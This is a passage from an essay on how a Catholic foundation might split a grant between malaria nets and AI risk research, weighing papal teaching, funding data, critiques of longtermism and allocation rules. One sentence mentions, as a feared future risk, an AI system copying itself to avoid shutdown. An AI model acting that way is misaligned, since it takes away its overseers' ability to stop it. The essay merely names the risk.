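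That link proves little, since people can accept an argument without sharing all the beliefs of the person who devised it. Many people who work on AI risk want humanity to survive more or less as it is and to stay in charge of its machines, so an objection to remaking human beings doesn't apply to them. They could even cite Leo against anyone content to see machines replace people.

The transhumanist in the example also injures his volunteers, while the trustees would not make the families in the malaria region worse off. That difference matters less if the foundation owes those families the nets, as it does under a threshold until it has contributed its share. If the trustees withheld that share for the sake of the future trillions, they would be imposing a sacrifice on the vulnerable in very much the sense that Leo condemns. Once they had contributed it, they could spend the remaining money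 on AI research without imposing such a sacrifice.

Some limit of this kind is needed in any case, because Catholics accept many policies that burden vulnerable people. A quarantine may keep a street trader from earning for two weeks, and a bishop can support it if the government feeds her family in the meantime. Leo was probably objecting to people who treat the poor as expendable, since he cannot have meant to rule out every burden on a poor person for the sake of others.

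The AI applicant can use the warning against some of the people she hopes to restrain. Suppose a company director admits his next system carries a small risk of catastrophe, but says the risk is worth taking because AI will eventually cure cancer. He is imposing that risk on everyone, including labourers who have never used AI and would probably be among the last to receive the cure. He has also decided for them that the risk is necessary. Paragraph 117 fits this case better than it fits the trustees' decision, because the director would actively expose people to danger for the sake of technological progress.

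Both applications are arguments by analogy, and the trustees should present them that way. They would be wrong to tell the bishop that Leo has condemned longtermism, because the paragraph is aimed at something else. They could write that his objection to sacrificing the vulnerable for a technological future also counts against using the astronomical argument to refuse people basic help. A longtermist on the board could disagree with that claim and still accept the pope's authority.

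### Why the encyclical leaves out superintelligence

*Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticised *Magnifica Humanitas* for omitting superintelligence and catastrophic risk. A Christian author on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint. The Vatican had mentioned both subjects in a less authoritative document only sixteen months before *Magnifica Humanitas*.

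One explanation is the kind of letter Leo was writing. Popes in the tradition of *Rerum Novarum* usually write about injustices that people are already suffering, and Leo XIII wrote that encyclical decades after the first factories opened. Leo may also have been cautious, since the Vatican had called general AI hypothetical and a pope may not want to commit the Church's teaching to a forecast that could look foolish in ten years. Or he may have thought that the 2025 note was enough, or that talk of superintelligence would distract readers from workers who were losing their jobs. These are guesses about his motives, and more than one could be true.

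Leo may have left out catastrophe because he began with the poor, and this is the explanation that matters most to the trustees. If following the preferential option for the poor tends to make people overlook large dangers, that would be a serious objection to using it to judge a grant for AI risk work.

The 2025 note is some evidence against this explanation. The Vatican began it from similar principles, including human dignity and the common good, and ended by saying that the true measure of our humanity will be how we use AI to include the most vulnerable. Yet it still discussed existential risk. The comparison is imperfect because the note was issued under a different pope, its opening chapters are about the nature of intelligence, and existential risk comes up in connection with war rather than poverty.

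*Laudato Si'* is a better test. Francis defended the option for the poor in that encyclical and also wrote at length about damage to the whole planet, so beginning with the poor didn't prevent him from seeing a global danger. But farmers and fishermen could already describe what a changing climate was doing to them, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

This suggests a weakness in the standpoint reading that the trustees can correct. If they ask families in the malaria region what they fear, they will hear about fever, debt and officials who ignore them. They are unlikely to hear about an AI system that copies itself to avoid being shut down, just as they would have heard little about a new virus the year before it appeared. The poor can't know from experience about problems nobody has met yet. The trustees therefore need to hear from people who study AI as well as from the poor,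 and the researchers should have to explain their fears plainly enough for a mother in the region to question them.

A pope does not withdraw an earlier Vatican warning by leaving it out of a later letter, so the sentence about existential risk demanding serious attention still stands. The trustees can't conclude from Leo's omission that the danger is unreal or that they may not spend money on it. But the AI applicant can't cite the encyclical to support her view of how likely a catastrophe is. She has to persuade the trustees with evidence, just as the malaria applicant has to show that her nets work.

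## Dividing a budget and defending the division

The two applicants are competing for the same money from the trustees. Malaria prevention and AI risk work may or may not also compete for other donors' money. This matters because the foundation's money will usually do more good in a cause that other donors are leaving than in one they are entering.

### Where the money is going

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The figures for the field's main funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and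 an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Even so, the field is less neglected than it was when Greaves and MacAskill made their estimates.

Coefficient Giving is giving more to global health as well. It had promised GiveWell $175 million for 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in what it calls a "one-off surge". GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025. According to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, and its malaria team expects to direct nearly three times as much as in 2025. In October, Coefficient Giving also announced that it would give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

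Government aid is far larger than any of this, but it is shrinking. The OECD (2026), whose members are mostly rich countries, put official aid at $174.3 billion in 2025. That was 23.1 per cent less than in 2024 after adjusting for inflation, the largest annual fall on record. Aid from the United States fell by 56.9 per cent. *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (OECD, 2026) forecasts a further fall of 6.9 per cent in net aid in 2026. The OECD also expects health aid to drop by 29 to 46 per cent, or $5 billion to $8 billion, between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control to drop by up to 59.6 per cent.

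The OECD attributes these cuts to strained government budgets, geopolitical tension and pressure to spend more on defence and domestic needs. AI risk work did not cause them, and if every dollar on Manifund's list for 2026 had gone to health instead, it would have replaced less than two-fifths of the lost health aid.

A critic can still object that although both budgets grew, the health budget might have grown more, since the same fortune funds both. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety and related work in August alone. At the running case's price of $5,000 a life, that sum would save about 70,000 people from malaria, although the price would rise as the easiest places to reach ran out.

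The recent figures give the trustees reason to favour the nets. Governments are leaving gaps that a small foundation can help to fill. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* records 25 grants, worth $53 million, that responded directly to the aid cuts, and 53 per cent of that money went to malaria prevention. The AI applicant has to explain why she needs the foundation's money in a year when one funder expects to give out $1 billion.

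She may have a good explanation. Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", and reports that it is short of staff rather than money. She may also want donors with no stake in the companies her policy staff hope to regulate. The second-largest donor on Manifund's list for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI. A modest grant from a Catholic foundation could help her criticise OpenAI freely.

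The applicant could also redesign her project. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient programme worth $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially for people in poorer countries. The programme was mainly for research, policy and similar work, and excluded building new AI tools. A project of this kind might study what happens to a country's clinics when an AI system that manages their supplies fails. The trustees would find it easier to defend than research with no stated connection to the poor.

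### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The two causes might also compete for attention. Critics of AI risk work often claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons.

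Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

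| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for the number of tests.

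The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, and no less worried about immediate harm in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, from Study 2, worry about immediate harm fell by 0.42, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi looked for the same effect in the larger third study and did not find it. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

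This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, but weak evidence about foundations. The participants were members of the public who had just read five headlines, whereas a board might hear about superintelligence for years. The immediate harms in the study were also harms from AI, so it didn't test whether the headlines made people care less about problems outside AI, such as malaria. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

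Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or". That is reasonable advice about what to worry about, but any money the trustees spend on one cause is unavailable for another.

### Whether longtermism protects the wealthy

Some critics on the left think the competition is over more than budgets. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that longtermists divert attention from present misery and leave the economic arrangements behind it unexamined. In her view, rich donors like longtermism because it lets them think of themselves as humanity's rescuers without asking how they made their money or whether voters should have decided how to spend it. She adds that tax exemptions for private charities remove large sums from public control.

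Crary also objects to the way longtermists compare outcomes from an abstract point of view that is supposed to belong to nobody. She thinks that people cannot recognise injustice from this point of view, because they would need to know the history of a particular group and of those who profited from its losses. For instance, a map of child deaths would not show which company had bought a village's land.

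One of Crary's examples directly opposes the option for the poor. In his 2013 thesis, Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries is substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. He later added a note denying that their lives are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that he has not disowned the reasoning. Few longtermists today would recommend favoring rich countries, but anyone who values lives mainly by their effect on the distant future will sometimes have a reason to put better-off people first.

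Émile Torres, a historian of ideas, makes similar charges in the Current Affairs interview *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the ways of giving that do the most good. Torres argues that effective altruists work within existing systems of power and hardly ever discuss how colonialism made some countries poor. Torres also complains that the movement spends much of its money on itself, citing an estate near Oxford that cost £15 million.

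Both critics object to the nets as well. Buying bednets helped make effective altruism known, but Crary rejects Peter Singer's proposal that the movement return to fighting present-day poverty, because she thinks effective altruists can't see the structural causes of poverty either. Gutiérrez had doubts about aid and would have shared much of her concern. A trustee who quotes Crary against the AI grant should therefore be ready to explain why the foundation is buying nets rather than, say, supporting the region's farm workers against their landlords.

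The charge about wealth is only partly fair to AI risk work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Those measures would restrict some of the richest companies in the world, but other safety work could suit those companies. If the applicant's researchers run tests that a developer ought to fund, the foundation will be subsidizing the developer's shareholders. The trustees can ask the applicant who else funds her and whether her group has ever published anything a donor disliked.

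Jacobin's *The Socialist Case for Longtermism* opens by replying from within the left that socialists want to move power from a ruling class to the many, and that people not yet born are another "many" over whom the living have power. The argument uses a version of Parfit's broken-glass example, and it shows that concern for future people is not exclusive to billionaires. But the child who steps on the glass exists, so the example supports the claims of the future poor, not claims on behalf of people who will never be born. The argument also does not answer the complaint about rich donors.

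### Four ways to divide the million

The trustees can compare four rules for dividing the money. The calculations below count only people alive today, so a million dollars is expected to save 200 lives if spent on nets and about 8 if spent on the AI grant.

Under the first rule, everything goes to the poor until a threshold is met. Suppose that nets for the whole region cost 4 million dollars and that governments and other donors have promised 2.4 million, leaving a gap of 1.6 million. If one other foundation of similar size can help, each one's fair share is half the gap, or 800,000 dollars, and the trustees may spend the remaining 200,000 of their 1 million on AI research. If a government then withdraws 400,000 dollars, the gap grows to 2 million, and the foundation's half is its entire budget.

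This rule is close to what popes and bishops have taught about basic needs, and the trustees could explain it to a mother in the region without embarrassment. It also responds to the aid cuts, as a rule based on need should. But the AI applicant could lose her grant whenever a donor country's parliament cuts aid, and the OECD projects further cuts until at least 2028. The rule may also encourage governments to withdraw aid, since they can see that charities will pay in their place.

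Under the second rule, a weighted sum, the trustees choose a priority weight and look for the division with the highest total. If each dollar does as much good as the one before, that division always puts everything in one place, because if the first dollar does more good spent on nets, so does the last. On the running case's figures, everything goes to the nets. If the AI grant cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁷, raising the weight from 6 to 7 would move the whole million from the AI grant to the nets.

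Splitting the money makes sense only if returns diminish, meaning that later dollars do less good than earlier ones. Suppose the nets do the most good in the worst-hit districts, the AI applicant's first project is much better than her second, and her full programme would cut the risk by 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, twelve times the usual assumption.

| Use of the money | Cost | Expected lives saved | Lives per 100,000 dollars |
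|---|---|---|---|
| Nets in the worst-hit districts | 600,000 | 150 | 25 |
| Nets in the other districts | 400,000 | 50 | 12.5 |
| First AI project | 400,000 | 80 | 20 |
| Second AI project | 600,000 | 20 | 3.3 |

Without a weight for the poor, the trustees would fund the work in the first and third rows and save 230 lives in expectation, more than either applicant could save alone. If a tenth of the people saved by the AI work are extremely poor, the trustees would move the 400,000 dollars back to the nets at any weight for the poor above about 1.7.

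Large funders face diminishing returns. As its funds grew, GiveWell lowered its minimum standard from 8 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark to 6 times, so its weakest grants may now do a quarter less good per dollar. But it was planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars more. One million dollars will hardly change the returns to malaria prevention, although it could be all that a small research group can usefully spend.

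A weighted sum is appealing because trustees have to state what they believe and anyone can check the result. But if an applicant brings the billions of future people back into the sum, their numbers can outweigh any reasonable priority given to the poor.

The trustees could avoid that by fixing a share for the poor and leaving the rest free. They might promise 70 per cent to the poor every year and spend the other 30 per cent on any good purpose. The nets would then save an expected 140 lives. A larger estimate of the future population could not reduce the 70 per cent, and both applicants could hire staff and plan ahead. A fixed share would also give the trustees a figure, which the bishops at Medellín did not.

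Any such figure is partly arbitrary, though, and a board that has paid its 70 per cent may feel it has done its duty and stop asking whether the poor need more. The trustees can guard against this by treating the share as a minimum and reviewing it when official aid falls.

The fourth rule sets up separate funds for separate duties. One fund would meet the foundation's duty to people in need, and another would help protect everyone from serious dangers. Bed nets would compete for money with clinics and clean water, while AI research would compete with pandemic preparation. Each fund could have advisers who knew the subject, and nobody would have to weigh a feverish child against a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk. Coefficient Giving already divides some of its health spending this way. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) invites proposals for new funds, each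 with one manager responsible for solving one problem.

Separate funds suit people who think, as Riedener does, that avoiding reckless danger and helping the needy are different kinds of duty. But the trustees still have to decide how to divide the budget between the funds. If they put 600,000 dollars in the fund for avoiding danger and 400,000 in the fund for the needy, they have chosen a fixed share of 60 per cent for the first. The first fund may also be empty in a year when the second is full.

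| Rule | Nets | AI work | Lives saved by nets | Lives saved by AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, with a share of 800,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Weighted sum, constant returns | 1,000,000 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Fixed share of 70 per cent | 700,000 | 300,000 | 140 | 2.5 |
| Separate funds of 600,000 and 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 120 | 3.3 |

Trustees who adopt a threshold can combine it with parts of the other rules. They could calculate the foundation's share of basic needs each year, publish it as a minimum percentage, and give the AI applicant a year's notice before reducing her grant. A weighted sum would still help them choose between nets and a clinic, whose benefits are similar enough to compare.

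### How the decision goes wrong

A board can follow any of these rules and still deceive itself. The minutes and the budget will usually show it.

In her first proposal, the applicant says her work will protect people now living. When the trustees answer that the nets would save more of them, she submits a second proposal that mentions a hundred trillion future lives. She may have believed in this argument all along, so the change doesn't prove she was dishonest, but a board that accepts the new figure has allowed the argument to be chosen to fit the conclusion. The trustees can prevent this by writing down, before they see any totals, whose interests they will count.

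Poor communities lose aid without being consulted. The budget shows a smaller distribution of bed nets, but the minutes record no meeting with anyone who would have slept under them, so families learn of the cut when the delivery doesn't come. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a wider version of this error. It quotes a complaint that wealthy groups in the global North, by concentrating on existential risk, are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", though it does not dismiss the risk itself.

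The malaria applicant can make the same mistake. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, suggests that large international charities are best placed to absorb a sudden increase in funding because they already have the legal and financial systems. A women's group that has repaired nets in the region for ten years may have no such systems, and the trustees will not hear from it unless they ask.

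People can invoke the poor to avoid discussing AI. A trustee might say that the foundation can't think about AI while children are dying, even though he has not read the evidence on AI and did not object when the board renovated its offices last year. He is applying the preferential option for the poor if he wants to spend the 200,000 dollars on bed nets, but if he wants a new boardroom, he is using poor people to end a discussion he dislikes.

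People outside the Church also try to set the subject aside. *Big bang, low bar* examines such critics, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. Their concern for present harm was reasonable, but it is no reason to refuse to investigate a possible future catastrophe.

Torres's story of the estate near Oxford is a warning to any funder that people working for a cause can end up spending its money on themselves. Retreats for people who already agree with one another are a bad sign in an AI group's budget, as is a gala dinner in a malaria charity's.

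### Two sets of reasons for the same grant

Suppose the trustees decide to give 800,000 dollars to malaria prevention and 200,000 to the AI applicant. They could explain it to the bishop like this:

> Aid for malaria has fallen, and we first set aside 800,000 dollars, which we judge to be our fair share of what the region needs this year. Families there told us that they want the nets before the rains and someone to mend them afterwards, and the grant now covers both. The other 200,000 dollars will fund AI work. Spending it on nets would probably save about 40 more lives, and we do not claim that the AI work will save as many. We are funding it because a few companies are building systems that could do great harm to people everywhere, including people who have no say in what the companies do. The group we are funding takes no money from those companies. In two years we will check whether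 governments or companies are using its tests. If our share of the region's needs has grown when the AI grant comes up for renewal, we will use this money for the families first.

Or they could send him this:

> A hundred trillion people may live after us. If each million dollars spent on AI research cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves 500 times as many lives as the same money spent on nets. On these figures, we ought to give AI research the whole million. We are keeping most of the malaria programme for now because our donors are attached to it, and we expect to close it as they come to understand the argument. The families who lose their nets will make a necessary sacrifice for everyone who comes later.

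The option permits the first justification and rules out the second, although the two cheques are the same. The two justifications would lead to different decisions if the facts changed. If another government cut its aid, trustees who meant the first letter would move money from AI research to nets at the next renewal, while those who meant the second would not. If a philosopher raised the estimate of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸, only the second group would respond, by closing the malaria programme sooner. The second letter is also written as if the families had already agreed to their loss, with no sign that anyone has spoken to them.

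A Catholic who believes the foundation owes the whole million to people without nets will reject the first letter too, but it at least contains the facts she needs to object, including the 40 lives.

An AI safety group that works with a diocese can keep its belief that the far future matters and defend it under its own name. But it can't put that justification in a joint statement, because the diocese would then be telling the poor that they may have to wait for the sake of people who may never exist. The diocese, in turn, should not ask the group to pretend that it came to the subject through *Laudato Si'*.

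The group also has to be open in private about its reasons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of them work for advocacy organisations and want to mobilise people, so a campaigner might read this as advice to mention the poor because doing so is effective. If the bishop later discovers that the group chose its reasons to please him, he will have reason to doubt its evidence too. The two partners would do better to write down at the start which reasons they share, which they don't, and what will happen to the AI grant if the region needs the money.
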